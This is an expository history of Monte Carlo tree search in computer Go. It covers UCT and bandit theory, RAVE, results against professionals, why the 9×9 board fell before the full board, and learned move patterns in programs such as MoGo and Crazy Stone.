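Coulom and the Budapest researchers, Kocsis and Szepesvári, appear to have worked independently. *Rémi Coulom's Home Page* lists his paper under 19 May 2006, and Crazy Stone had won its KGS tournament before that. Kocsis and Szepesvári presented UCT in Berlin that September, but MoGo was already using it in July, so a version of their paper must have been available earlier. Neither side's paper cites the other's work. That doesn't prove that neither had heard of the other, but the two methods also differ in how they choose moves and back up values, which is easier to explain if neither side copied the other.

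Both papers cite Bouzy and Helmstetter's work on Go, the adaptive sampling algorithm of Chang and his colleagues, and a 2004 paper by Péret and Garcia on planning by selective sampling. Kocsis and Szepesvári considered Péret and Garcia's work the closest to their own, and took the sailing problem from it. Chang's algorithm already used upper confidence bounds and averages, but they explain that it did not store its results, so it had to start from nothing when it came to the same position again. UCT stores its results and uses them to direct the next playout.

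The step from these sources to MCTS was therefore fairly small. A program had to keep the tree in memory, run one playout at a time from the root, and let each result influence the next choice. Two groups took this step within months of each other, which suggests that earlier ideas had led up to it. Faster computers may have helped by making playouts a credible method in Go, but UCT's first tests did not depend on fast Go playouts.

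MoGo, by contrast, was not an independent invention. Its programmers cite both papers, and Wang and Gelly thank Coulom for sharing his experience of programming Crazy Stone. Coulom and Rémi Munos, one of MoGo's five original programmers, both belonged to the SequeL research group. Coulom thanks Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go, and says much of his inspiration came from discussions with them.

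Coulom soon borrowed from UCT in turn. He notes on the web page for his 2006 paper that he has since made many improvements to the algorithm. His slides from November 2007 describe Crazy Stone's search as UCT, with plain averages in place of his carefully tuned mixture. In the 2006 paper, he had credited his advance over earlier methods mainly to that mixture.

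## Did bandit theory or engineering make the new programs strong?

UCT was based on a mathematical theory, whereas Coulom found much of Crazy Stone's method by trial and error. If the theory explains why the new programs were strong, the advance of 2006 was largely mathematical. Otherwise, most of the credit belongs to programmers who found by experiment what won games.

### What UCB1 guarantees

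Bandit theorists measure a gambler's performance by regret, which is the expected winnings from always playing the best slot machine minus the expected winnings from the gambler's actual choices. If the best machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another pays out the same amount 50 percent of the time, each play on the worse one adds 0.1 of a payout to the regret.

For many kinds of machine, no strategy can make regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of plays. UCB1 matches this limit up to a constant factor. Liu and Tsuruoka (2015), in *Adapting Improved Upper Confidence Bounds for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give its bound as

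regret after n plays = O(K ln n / Δ)

K is the number of machines, Δ is the gap in average payout between the best machine and a worse one, and O(…) means "at most a constant times".

The bound comes from the size of the bonus, √(2 ln t / N). After N plays on a machine, the probability that its average is too high by more than this amount is at most 1/t⁴, and so is the probability that it is too low by more than this amount. If the averages stay within these limits, UCB1 plays a worse machine only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, so it plays that machine at most 8 ln t / Δ² times.

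These numbers are large for Go. With a gap of 0.1, the limit after 10,000 plays is about 7,400 plays on a single bad machine. If a position has 80 moves and one is better than each of the others by 0.1, the limits for the 79 bad moves add up to more than the total number of playouts until that total reaches about 860,000. UCB1 usually does much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is almost useless for most positions in a Go program's tree.

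### From one machine to a tree

In the standard theory, slot machines pay out at fixed rates, but the results of a move in a search tree change as the program finds better replies. Kocsis and Szepesvári called this change drift and argued that UCB1 can cope with it. They started at the ends of the tree, where there is no drift, and worked upwards. Once the search at a position concentrates on the best move, the average result there approaches the right value, so the payouts at the position above it also settle down.

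For a tree of fixed depth, they concluded that the average error at the root shrinks at the rate (ln n)/n. Their bound on the probability of choosing a wrong move after n playouts is

C × n^(−(ρ/2)(Δ/36)²)

where C and ρ are constants. This falls to zero, but perhaps very slowly. If ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.1, halving the bound takes about 10^78,000 times as many playouts. UCT converged far faster than that in their own experiments, so the theorem does not explain how well it plays after a few thousand playouts.

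The proof also had a gap. Kocsis and Szepesvári left out most of the details for lack of space. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found that the fuller proof relies on an independence condition that does not hold in a tree, and that it requires regret to stay closer to its average than it does even with ordinary slot machines. They proved convergence for a version of UCT with a larger bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/√N instead of √(ln t / N). By then, Go programs had been winning with UCT and its descendants for thirteen years.

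### Go moves are not slot machines

Coulom considered bandit methods in 2006 but thought they fitted tree search badly, partly because the values of moves drift during the search. His other reason was that a gambler loses money on every bad play, whereas a Go program can examine any number of bad moves as long as it ends up playing a good one. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, accept both points in a footnote, although Gelly was one of MoGo's programmers. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best method for choosing one action at a time.

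The second objection is strongest at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, Coulom himself wanted the better moves to get more playouts. UCB1 gives them more, so it may suit tree search for a reason unrelated to regret.

If low regret makes programs strong, a rule with a better regret bound should play better Go. Liu and Tsuruoka adapted such a rule and played it against plain UCT on the 9×9 board, using uniformly random playouts. They ran 1,000 games for each of nine values of c, the constant that scales UCT's exploration bonus. With 1,000 playouts a move, the new rule won 56 percent of games on average, a lead of about 40 Elo points. With 3,000, it won 53 percent. Their changes may have removed the rule's regret guarantee, so this isn't a clean test of the theory. But the results varied little as c rose from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that the exact size of the bonus was not critical.

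### A tree that defeats UCT

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) described a tree on which UCT fails badly.

Suppose a player chooses between two moves, A and B, 20 times, and the reward depends only on when the player first chooses B. The reward is 0.95 if that happens on the first choice, 0.90 on the second, and so on down to 0 on the twentieth. It is 1 only if the player chooses A all 20 times.

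UCT tries B first at each step, and A then looks worse, because everything the program has seen after A pays at least 0.05 less. It chooses A only when A's bonus makes up the difference. If it has visited one position m times and the next position along the chain of A's s times, this requires

√(2 ln m / s) ≥ 1/20, or m ≥ e^(s/800)

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. Near the end of the chain, s is too small for the exponential to matter, so the number of visits only doubles with each step back towards the start. By their argument, before UCT first finds the best result, it must visit the position after four A's at least 32,768 times and the position after three A's at least e^41 times, or about 6 × 10^17. For the position after two A's, the number of visits has more than 300 trillion digits.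 By comparison, trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million playouts.

A larger bonus helps, but not enough. Coquelin and Munos tried one of the same form as Shah and his colleagues later used, and the number of playouts still grew as an exponential of an exponential of the depth. Orseau and Munos proved a similar result for the rule in AlphaGo. For 20 choices and a typical constant, their formula gives at least 10^77 playouts. (They state 10^200, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula needs base 2.)

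Coquelin and Munos also designed a safer bonus that grows with the remaining depth. In a tree 20 choices deep, its main term is about 32 million times larger at the first choice than at the last, for the same number of visits. A program using it would therefore divide its playouts almost equally between two moves for a very long time, even if every playout after one move won and every playout after the other lost. Go programmers wanted UCT because it could concentrate quickly on good moves, and protecting it against the worst case in this way removes that ability.

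Some Go positions, like the chain, can be solved only by a long, exact sequence, and Crazy Stone lost games in ladders and capturing races. But most Go positions are more forgiving. Gelly and colleagues suggest that methods based on playouts work best when the averages from a shallow search resemble those from a deeper one. This resemblance depends on the game and the playout policy, not on UCB1. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) makes the related point that worst-case results "do not explain the success of UCT in practice" in games such as Go. The convergence theorem applies to both Go and the chain, so it can't explain why UCT does well in Go and very badly in the chain.

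### How RAVE shares results between positions

The most important improvement to MoGo's search in 2007 was rapid action value estimation (RAVE). It brought back the all-moves-as-first averages that Brügmann had used in Gobble, but kept separate averages for each position in the tree.

For each move, the program stores the usual record of playouts in which the player made that move immediately. It also stores a second record of all playouts through the position in which the same player made the move then or later. In Gelly and colleagues' tree of twelve playouts, one of Black's moves had lost the only playout that began with it. But Black played that move at some point in nine of the playouts and won seven of them, so the move may be much better than its first record suggests.

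The program combines the two averages:

value = (1 − β) × ordinary average + β × all-moves-as-first average

MoGo first used the weight

β = √(k / (3n + k))

where n is the number of playouts through the position and k is the number at which the two averages count equally. With k = 1,000, β is 0.98 after 12 playouts, 0.88 after 100, 0.50 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. In the example, the value of Black's losing move rises from 0 to 0.76.

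The method helps because an average over few playouts is mostly noise. After 800 playouts on a 9×9 board, a move has about ten results of its own and about 400 under all-moves-as-first. The additional results reduce the standard error of its win rate from about 16 percentage points to 2.5. Most positions in a search tree never get more than a few playouts, so the program relies on the all-moves-as-first estimate for them throughout the search.

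The all-moves-as-first estimate is biased, since a move that saves a group on one turn may be useless five turns later. It did badly in Bouzy and Helmstetter's tests, but their program relied on the biased average for its final choice, while RAVE uses it mainly at the start and then gradually reduces its weight.

Gelly and Silver later derived a better weight by balancing noise against bias. It treats a move's all-moves-as-first record as if it were worth

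m / (1 + 4mb²)

ordinary playouts, where m is the number of playouts in that record and b is the bias. If b is 0.1, 400 such playouts are worth about 24 ordinary ones, and no number of them is worth more than 25. The new weight gained 80 Elo points on the 9×9 board and more than 100 on the full board. To derive it, Gelly and Silver assumed that the two averages were independent and that the way the program chose moves stayed the same during the search. They knew both assumptions were false.

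### What each part was worth

Gelly and Silver measured these improvements in 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.7.10, with MoGo running 3,000 playouts per move. Each win rate comes from 2,300 games, so its standard error is about one percentage point.

| MoGo's search | Win rate against GNU Go | Elo difference from GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| UCT | 24% | −200 |
| With RAVE, depending on k | 50–60% | 0 to +70 |
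| With RAVE and prior knowledge | 69% | +139 |

RAVE added 200 to 270 Elo points, and prior knowledge added about 70 more. When the program added a position to the tree, it gave each move an initial value that counted as if the move had already been tried in 50 playouts. The value came from a function that had learned, through self-play, which small arrangements of stones tend to win. This function worked better than MoGo's hand-written patterns.

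None of these gains came from faster hardware, because every version had the same number of playouts. RAVE should help most when playouts are scarce, as on a slow machine.

More computation also helped. The full version won 82 percent of its games with 10,000 playouts a move and 92 percent with ten minutes a game, which allowed between 20,000 and 300,000 playouts a move. Its CGOS rating rose from 1960 with 3,000 playouts a move to 2320 with ten minutes a game, a gain about as large as that from RAVE and prior knowledge combined.

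The table does not show what UCB1 contributed. Even the UCT version in the first row had MoGo's patterns in its playouts, and no row covers a tree search that simply follows the best average. Gelly and Silver report that UCT clearly beat such a greedy search in earlier tests, so UCB1's exploration bonus was useful in 2006.

### The bonus falls to zero

Once MoGo had RAVE and prior knowledge, Gelly and Silver found that the best value for the constant c was zero, which meant the program no longer gave neglected moves a bonus. *On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games with Alternate Moves* (Delattre and Fournier, 2017) reports that other researchers who tuned the selection rule also found that zero was often best.

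RAVE had come to serve the purpose of the exploration bonus. A gambler learns nothing about one slot machine by playing another, but under RAVE a move that the program does not choose now will often appear later in the same playout, which updates its average. Trying the move first just to learn more about it would take up a playout that the program could use on a better move.

Delattre and Fournier add that MoGo scored each move as (W + a)/(N + b), where W is the move's wins, N is its playouts, and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 2, for example, a move that loses its first playout scores one third instead of zero, so one unlucky playout is less likely to rule it out.

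Gelly and Silver could test thoroughly only with tens of thousands of playouts a move, and they thought the bonus might matter again with millions. AlphaGo, which used a neural network to suggest moves, used a different form of bonus. But MoGo was stronger with c at zero, where Kocsis and Szepesvári's theoretical guarantee does not apply because it requires c to be large enough.

### What the theory did contribute

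UCB1 was easy to program. It needs two counts for each move and one constant, far less than Crazy Stone's original rules required, and Coulom himself soon switched to UCT. Gelly and colleagues still valued UCT after its weaknesses were well known, because it was simple and easy to extend. RAVE, for example, changes how the program calculates a move's average and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. In a message to the computer Go mailing list, *After much effort, I think I understand most of the Gelly&Shriver*, one programmer worked through the method and thought the list's discussions should be enough for others to add it to their own programs.

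The theory also gave programmers a reason to expect that more playouts would keep helping. Earlier playout programs had stopped improving as playouts were added, and Crazy Stone's first matches were too short to show that tree search would avoid this. A theorem of eventual convergence, even with a gap in its proof, was a better reason than those matches to write faster code or add processors.

UCT probably attracted researchers too. Coulom presented his work at a computer games conference, while Kocsis and Szepesvári presented theirs at a machine learning conference. Within a few years researchers were using MCTS in Amazons, Hex, scheduling and language processing. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, the 2007 paper in which Gelly and Silver introduced RAVE, later won an award for lasting influence from a leading machine learning conference. Ukhanova (2017) notes in *Seminal Ideas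 from 2007* that Silver had by then become lead researcher on AlphaGo. Nobody can say how many of these people would have worked on Go without UCT.

Judging by the ratings, engineering seems to have produced most of the measured gain on the small board. MoGo already used the bandit rule in July 2006, when its CGOS rating was 1650. By April 2007 it had gained another 830 points, reaching 2480, through better playouts, RAVE, prior knowledge, tuning and possibly faster machines. Crazy Stone had passed 1800 with a selection rule that Coulom had not derived from UCB1. Both programs needed a growing search tree, but bandit theory was only one way to decide where to extend it.

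## Why the small board fell years before the full board, 2006 to 2010

In August 2006 MoGo was the top-rated program on the 9×9 board at CGOS. On 3 September it entered the formal division of the Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament, played on the full board with 58 minutes a side, and finished last of seven. GNU Go won, Indigo was second, and Crazy Stone came fifth.

That year's Computer Olympiad had split the same way. Crazy Stone won on the 9×9 board, but GNU Go won gold on the full board with 8 points out of 10, according to ICGA's *GNU Go*. The playout programs won on both boards a year later. ICGA's *12th Computer Olympiad, Go* reports that on the full board in 2007, MoGo won all seven of its games, Crazy Stone lost only to MoGo, and GNU Go lost only to those two.

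GNU Go could still win events on ordinary machines. The American Go E-Journal (2008) reports that it won 11 of 12 games in a tournament at the US Go Congress in August 2008, ahead of Many Faces of Go and Leela, a newer playout program. All the programs had to run on computers in a university lab. (One of them ran at half speed because nobody had plugged in its laptop.)

### Results against professionals

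MoGo first beat a professional on the 9×9 board in 2007, when it won one of three games against Guo Juan, 5 dan. That game was a blitz with ten minutes a side, and Black may not have given komi. In March 2008, MoGo beat Catalin Taranu, also 5 dan, in an even game with more thinking time. The next day it lost to Taranu on the full board, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favor.

On 7 August 2008, MoGo beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, in what the American Go E-Journal calls a one-hour game. The 1.5-point margin is a poor guide to how close the game was, because Kim noticed that MoGo played safe once it was ahead, even if it lost some stones by doing so. Kim easily won two faster games, giving MoGo nine and eleven stones, and lost one when he gave it twelve.

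The Mogo Team wrote to the computer Go mailing list the next day that the program had used 25 nodes of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens, with 800 cores in all. The computer-go.info site mistakenly lists 800 nodes with four cores each, which would make 3,200 cores.

Four weeks later Crazy Stone, running on eight cores, beat Kaori Aoba, a 4-dan professional, with an eight-stone handicap. In December it beat her again with seven stones, which remi-coulom.fr's *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup* describes as the smallest handicap at which a program had beaten a professional. On the European scale Aoba was a little over one amateur rank weaker than Kim. These games therefore put Crazy Stone at about MoGo's strength or slightly above it, with a hundredth of the cores.

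MoGo's games that September support the same conclusion. Olivier Teytaud, one of its programmers, reported that on 16 cores it won all five of its games against a 5-dan amateur who gave it four stones. On 480 cores it beat two 6-dan amateurs who gave it five. Both results suggest a strength of at least 1 dan, so thirty times as many cores made no visible difference, although the samples are far too small to rule out a gain of a rank or two.

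Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan professional who won the 2007 LG Cup, is the most useful opponent for comparing the boards because he played the leading programs on both. The table counts the programs' wins listed on computer-go.info.

| Date | Programs | 9×9, no handicap | 19×19, seven stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | MoGo | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| August 2009 | Fuego, Many Faces, MoGo, Zen | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
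| October 2009 | MoGoTW | 1 of 3 | none played |
| July 2010 | Fuego, Many Faces, MoGo, Zen | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | | 3 of 17 | 1 of 10 |

The programs did about as well against Chou in even games on the small board as they did with seven handicap stones on the full board. Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat him in an even game as White in August 2009, and MoGoTW, a French-Taiwanese version of MoGo, did so as Black that October. Both wins came before the even-game win of July 2010 that is often credited to MoGoTW.

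After the July games, Chou rated the best programs at 1 dan amateur on the full board (Müller 2010, *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*). On the 9×9 board, he thought they would win at least six games out of ten against him if they always had White.

White's advantage explains some of the programs' early success on the small board. Komi was 7.5 points, which experts considered too high for 9×9, and the professionals won all their 9×9 games with White in Barcelona. Differences in skill also affect results less on the small board. The games are short, and by Brügmann's estimate one handicap stone on 9×9 is worth four or five ranks, so a program several ranks weaker than its opponent can still win some even games. Professionals also have less practice on 9×9, because they spend most of their time on the full board.

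"Fell" is a little strong for the 9×9 board, because ten professionals won 21 of 30 even games there against MoGoTW in June 2011. On a 7×7 board MoGoTW won all 20 games, though the komi of 9.5 may have helped it.

### How many playouts each move gets

A program completes fewer playouts on the full board than on a 9×9 board, and has to divide them among more moves. The original Crazy Stone ran about 17,000 playouts a second from an empty 9×9 board.

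Crazy Stone's 9×9 games against GNU Go lasted 81.5 moves on average, according to remi-coulom.fr's *Crazy Stone:0003-11*, a log of 100 games from January 2006. A full-board game lasts about 300 moves. If playouts lengthen in proportion and the time per move stays the same, the program would complete about 4,600 playouts a second on the full board. In the table, it has 30 seconds for its first move and divides its playouts equally.

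| | 9×9 | 19×19 |
|---|---|---|
| Playouts in 30 seconds | 510,000 | 140,000 |
| Legal first moves | 81 | 361 |
| Playouts for each first move | 6,300 | 380 |
| Playouts for each pair of a move and a reply | 79 | 1 |

Each first move gets about sixteen times as many playouts on the small board as on the full board. The ratio depends on playout length. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) assumes that full-board playouts from positions taken during games average 200 moves, which gives a ratio of eleven.

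MCTS gives some moves more playouts than others, but it needs playouts to identify those moves. As Rimmel and colleagues point out, plain UCT tries every legal move in a position once before it tries any of them again. This takes 361 playouts on an empty full board, and the process starts over at every new position in the tree. Most positions a few moves down never get that many visits, so the program chooses moves there with almost no information about which are better.

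### Fights that playouts misjudge

A 9×9 board has room for one or two fights, while a full board may have five or more in progress. If a playout has an 80 percent chance of settling each fight correctly, it has only a 33 percent chance of settling all of five independent fights correctly.

The tree can correct such mistakes only where it is deep enough, and that depth is harder to reach when there are several fights on the board. Suppose the search has found a six-move sequence in one corner. If Black first makes a threat on the other side of the board and White answers it, the corner is unchanged, but the position is now in a different branch and the search has to find the same sequence again. Rimmel and colleagues list this lack of sharing between branches among the unsolved problems. RAVE shares averages for single moves, which isn't enough when their order matters.

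Capturing races are especially difficult because one wrong move can reverse the result. If a player must play five exact answers and a playout has a 50 percent chance of choosing each one, only one playout in 32 will, on average, get the whole sequence right. Rimmel and colleagues note that playouts may give each side about a 50 percent chance in a race that one side has clearly won.

Programs also misjudged groups with one large eye space. Such a group may look safe, but the opponent can prevent it from making two eyes by playing at the key point inside, a move Go players call nakade. The tree search often missed this move because neither side gained anything visible from the first move inside the space, and random playouts rarely found the right point. MoGo's programmers added a rule to play in the centre of three empty points surrounded by enemy stones. With this rule, MoGo solved four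 of the five examples that Rimmel and colleagues show, but not the fifth, which had a more complicated shape.

### The games on Jeju Island

In August 2009 four leading programs played twelve scheduled games on the Korean island of Jeju against Chou and Shen-Su Chang, a 6-dan amateur. They won three of the eight 9×9 games, all without a handicap. On the full board they had handicaps of seven stones against Chou and four against Chang, and won one of four games. MoGo lost an extra game to Chou, again with a seven-stone handicap.

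More hardware did not mean better results. Zen won both its 9×9 games against Chang on a Mac with eight cores, while MoGo lost all its games on 640 cores. Chang was weaker than Chou, but also beat MoGo on the full board. Fuego used 80 cores and Many Faces used 32.

In the full-board losses, programs built large frameworks (loosely surrounded areas that might become territory) and neglected the corners. Chou took all four corners from Many Faces and then invaded its framework as well. Zen had a good position at move 65 but then lost three corners it had failed to defend. A big framework can win the game on a 9×9 board, as it did for Zen against Chang, but on the full board it has many more weak points to defend. Playouts probably overvalue frameworks because an invasion played with random moves usually fails.

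The programs were good at killing weak groups but overestimated their chances of doing so. In its four-stone game against Chang, MoGo kept trying to kill two white stones it could not catch, and lost part of the centre. In its game against Chou, it lost a capturing race in a corner, but its evaluation did not reflect the loss until he had played the race out. Fuego's only full-board win came after Chang invaded at the wrong point, when the right one would have won him the game.

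Programs also lost games on the small board because of capturing races. Many Faces lost one 9×9 game in a race and another because of a seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Programs had more chances to make the same mistakes on the full board.

Müller's report from Barcelona a year later shows how such mistakes affect the score. In a 13×13 game, Fuego was behind by about 26 points to 18 with most of the board settled, yet after more than three million playouts it estimated its chance of winning at 60 percent. In more than half the playouts, Black, Fuego's colour, captured a group of white stones that was actually safe. Müller repeated the analysis with 10,000 playouts and with up to ten million. More playouts improved the estimate for a capturing race elsewhere on the board but not for the safe group.

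He also followed one playout move by move. A capture accidentally endangered a white block that had been safe, and random white moves later destroyed the eyes of another white group. Black won because the outcomes of both fights had reversed in its favor.

Individual weaknesses were hard to fix without weakening the program elsewhere. Müller wrote a routine that greatly improved Fuego's handling of seki, but he left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall. Rimmel and colleagues report a similar disappointment with criticality, a statistic that measures how strongly control of each point correlates with winning. It was the only tool they knew of for detecting capturing races, but it failed in Zen and barely helped MoGo.

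### Would faster processors have closed the gap?

If the full board differed from the small board only in needing sixteen times as much computation, progress on it should have lagged by four doublings of processor speed, or eight years at two years per doubling. If a program needs the same number of playouts for every pair of moves, the factor is 73 and the lag is just over twelve years.

Against other programs, the actual delay between success on the small board and on the full board was one year. Faster processors could have supplied only a small part of a sixteenfold increase in computing power in that time, though some programmers may also have used more processors. On the full board, Crazy Stone won 2 of 10 games at the 2006 Computer Olympiad and 6 of 7 in 2007. According to a 2007 description on Game AI Forum, the program improved because pattern knowledge made its playouts better and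 removed bad moves from its search.

Progressive widening also directly reduced the extra computation that the larger board required. A program using it ranks the legal moves by how promising they look and considers only about n^K of them after n playouts, where K is between 1/4 and 1/2. After 10,000 playouts with K at 1/4, it considers about ten moves on either board. If the ranking is good, the full board's only remaining disadvantage is its longer playouts, and the factor of sixteen falls to less than four.

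Supercomputers offer another test, because they give programmers computing power that they would otherwise have to wait eight years for. In August 2009 MoGo did far worse on the full board than on the small one, even with forty times as many cores. Running on 16 cores late that month, it beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in one of three even 9×9 games. Eight days earlier, on 640 cores, it had lost to Chang on the full board with a four-stone handicap.

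Forty times as many cores give less than forty times the search, because a playout cannot be guided by the results of others running at the same time. In the match against Kim, MoGo's nodes exchanged results only every 350 milliseconds. But even at 40 percent efficiency, the larger machine would have made up the factor of sixteen. It would not have made up a factor of 73, so this comparison counts against the eight-year estimate but not the twelve-year one. Müller's test is harder to explain by a lack of speed, since the safe stones were still misjudged with a thousand times as many playouts.

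Full-board programs still improved a great deal. Gelly and colleagues put the strongest older programs at 6 kyu on KGS and Zen at 4 dan by about 2011, a gain of nine ranks. If processor speed doubles every two years, it increases less than sixfold in five years. Developers also added RAVE, learned patterns and rules for local fights during this period, and moved some programs to larger machines.

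Observers in 2008 expected computers to close the remaining gap soon. David Doshay, who had suggested the match against Kim, told the American Go E-Journal that he suspected "the next nine will fall quickly now". Bob Hearn, who was in the audience, wrote that the days of human superiority might be numbered if Moore's law held (Boylston Chess Club, *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*, 2008).

AlphaGo, which used neural networks, became the first program to win an even full-board game against a professional in October 2015, seven and a half years after MoGo's even 9×9 win over Taranu. That gap is close to the eight-year estimate only by coincidence. According to Lee and colleagues, from 2012 until then the best programs had needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals, even though processors kept getting faster.

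## Learned patterns and playout policies, 2006 to 2014

MoGo gained more from better playouts than from RAVE and prior knowledge combined. With 3,000 uniformly random playouts a move, its UCT search won 2 percent of 9×9 games against GNU Go. With MoGo's hand-written playout policy, the same search won 24 percent, as Gelly and Silver report in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*. This was a gain of about 490 Elo points, whereas RAVE and prior knowledge together added at most 340.

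### MoGo's patterns and forced replies

Gelly, Wang, Munos and Teytaud presented this policy in 2006, in *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*. According to Wang and Gelly, the program chooses each move of a playout by working down a short list:

1. If the last move put a block in atari, play a move that saves the block, by capturing stones or by gaining liberties.
2. Otherwise, play a move on one of the eight points around the last move, if it matches a pattern.
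3. Otherwise, capture something anywhere on the board.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

If several moves qualify at a step, the program picks one at random. Each pattern covers a 3×3 square centred on the empty point where the new stone would go, and specifies which surrounding points must be black, white or empty and which don't matter. The patterns describe common moves such as cutting between two enemy stones, bending around a stone (a hane) and blocking along the edge.

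The program's evaluations were more accurate when it looked for patterns only next to the last stone than when it searched the whole board for the same patterns. A pattern move next to the last stone is often an answer to it, so playouts began to contain sequences of attack and defence instead of scattered stones.

In a test with 70,000 playouts a move, the pattern-based policy raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41 to 80 percent, a gain of about 300 Elo points. Extra computation helped much less. With uniformly random playouts, MoGo won 26 percent of games at 5 seconds a move and 52 percent at 60 seconds, a gain of about 190 points for twelve times as much thinking time. At that rate, matching the gain from the patterns would have taken about fifty times as much computation, or eleven years of processor growth at two years per doubling. The real figure is probably higher, because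 the gains from extra time were already shrinking. The patterns slowed MoGo only modestly, from 6,000 playouts a second to 4,300.

### Pattern strengths learned from expert games

MoGo's programmers wrote their patterns by hand and had to guess which ones would help. *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) showed how a program could learn the value of thousands of patterns from game records.

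His method treats each expert move as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves. Each move is a team of features, such as "captures a block" or "is close to the last move", and each feature has a strength. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths, and its probability is

P(move) = strength of the move / total strength of all legal moves

This is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Elo ratings.

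The table compares three moves using strengths that Coulom's program learned. Distance is the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps plus the larger of the two, so a neighbouring point is at distance 2 and a diagonal one at distance 3. The moves share every other feature, so those features cancel out.

| Move | Features and their strengths | Strength of the move | Probability |
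|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extends a block just put in atari (11.37), distance 3 from the last move (2.84) | 32.3 | 85% |
| B | Captures a block that is not in a ladder (3.43), distance 5 (1.58) | 5.4 | 14% |
| C | Puts its own stones in atari (0.06), distance 2 (4.32) | 0.3 | 1% |

To find the strengths, the program looks for the values that make the experts' actual moves most probable. It cannot calculate these directly, so it uses minorization-maximization. At each step, it replaces the function it wants to maximize with a simpler one that equals it at the current estimate and is never higher anywhere else. The maximum of the simpler function is easy to calculate, and moving there cannot make the experts' moves less probable. The resulting rule for each feature is

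new strength = W / Σ (C / E)

W is the number of times experts chose a move with the feature, and the sum covers all positions. E is the total strength of all legal moves in a position. C is the total strength of the moves that have the feature, leaving out the feature's own strength.

In an example with 100 positions and three legal moves in each, one move per position has a certain feature, and experts choose that move 60 times. The other two moves each have a fixed strength of 1. If the feature also starts at 1, C is 1 and E is 3, so the new strength is 60 / (100/3) = 1.8. E is now 3.8, so the next step gives 2.28, and the one after that gives 2.57. The values approach 3, which matches the experts' choices because 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) is 60 percent.

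Earlier programs had rated a pattern by how often experts played it when it was available. This ignores the strength of the alternatives, so it underrates a good pattern that usually appears alongside even better ones. Coulom's rule gives a pattern more credit when experts chose it over strong alternatives, and less when the move had other good features.

Coulom trained the program on 652 games between strong players on KGS, which took about an hour. It learned strengths for 16,780 shapes, along with features for captures, ladders, distances and the results of 63 random playouts. On games outside the training set, its first choice matched the expert's move 34.9 percent of the time, the best rate yet published in an academic paper. An earlier system by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel had used 181,000 games and 12 million shapes. That system predicted openings better than Coulom's, probably because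 it had memorised standard sequences, but did worse in the middle of the game.

Move predictions that matched the expert's choice a third of the time were useful only when combined with a search. Coulom found that a program that always played its top prediction was "terribly weak", because it made good-looking moves and then huge blunders.

### Progressive widening

Crazy Stone used the learned strengths in both its playouts and its search tree. In playouts, it drew moves at random according to their probabilities, using only features that it could calculate quickly. In the tree, where it had more time for each position, it used all the features to rank moves for progressive widening. Chaslot and colleagues independently invented a similar method and named it progressive unpruning.

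The program adds the nth move in the ranking after

100 × (1.4ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

playouts through the position. The second move enters after 40 playouts, the tenth after about 2,000 and the twentieth after about 60,000. In principle, this only delays a move, whereas Bouzy's progressive pruning discarded it. In practice the delay can be endless: the fiftieth move would have to wait for 1.4 billion playouts. Everything therefore depends on a ranking that seldom puts a good move far down.

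Coulom tested both uses against GNU Go 3.6, playing 170 games for each result on the small board and 192 on the full board. Crazy Stone ran on a single 2.2 GHz processor throughout.

| Board and time per game | No learned patterns | Patterns in playouts | Patterns in playouts and progressive widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, 1.5 minutes | 38% | 68% | 91% |
| 19×19, 32 minutes | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 19×19, 128 minutes | not tested | not tested | 57% |

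On the 9×9 board, the two steps added about 220 and 260 Elo points. On the full board, a program that loses 192 games in a row probably has a true win rate below about 1.5 percent, so progressive widening added at least 600 points there. Quadrupling the thinking time added about 140. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed a machine several hundred times faster to gain as much. This extrapolation is crude, and Coulom did not test progressive widening without patterns in the playouts, but faster processors alone seem unlikely to have produced the same gain in a year or two.

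Crazy Stone's rank on KGS also improved. Coulom's slides from November 2007 put the version without patterns at about 30 kyu on the full board and the version with patterns and progressive widening at 2 kyu. Lee and colleagues write that his learning method influenced Go programs until 2014, when neural networks began to predict expert moves more accurately.

### Why a stronger playout policy can weaken the search

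In the same 2007 paper, Gelly and Silver found that better moves do not always make playouts more accurate. They took the values learned through self-play, which had worked well as prior knowledge in the tree, and used them to choose the moves in playouts, with some randomness added. When neither policy used search, the learned one beat MoGo's hand-written one by a margin of over 90 percent.

They then put each policy into a UCT search with 5,000 playouts a move and played against GNU Go at its lowest level:

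| Playout policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 9% |
| Learned from self-play | 9% |
| MoGo's hand-written patterns | 49% |

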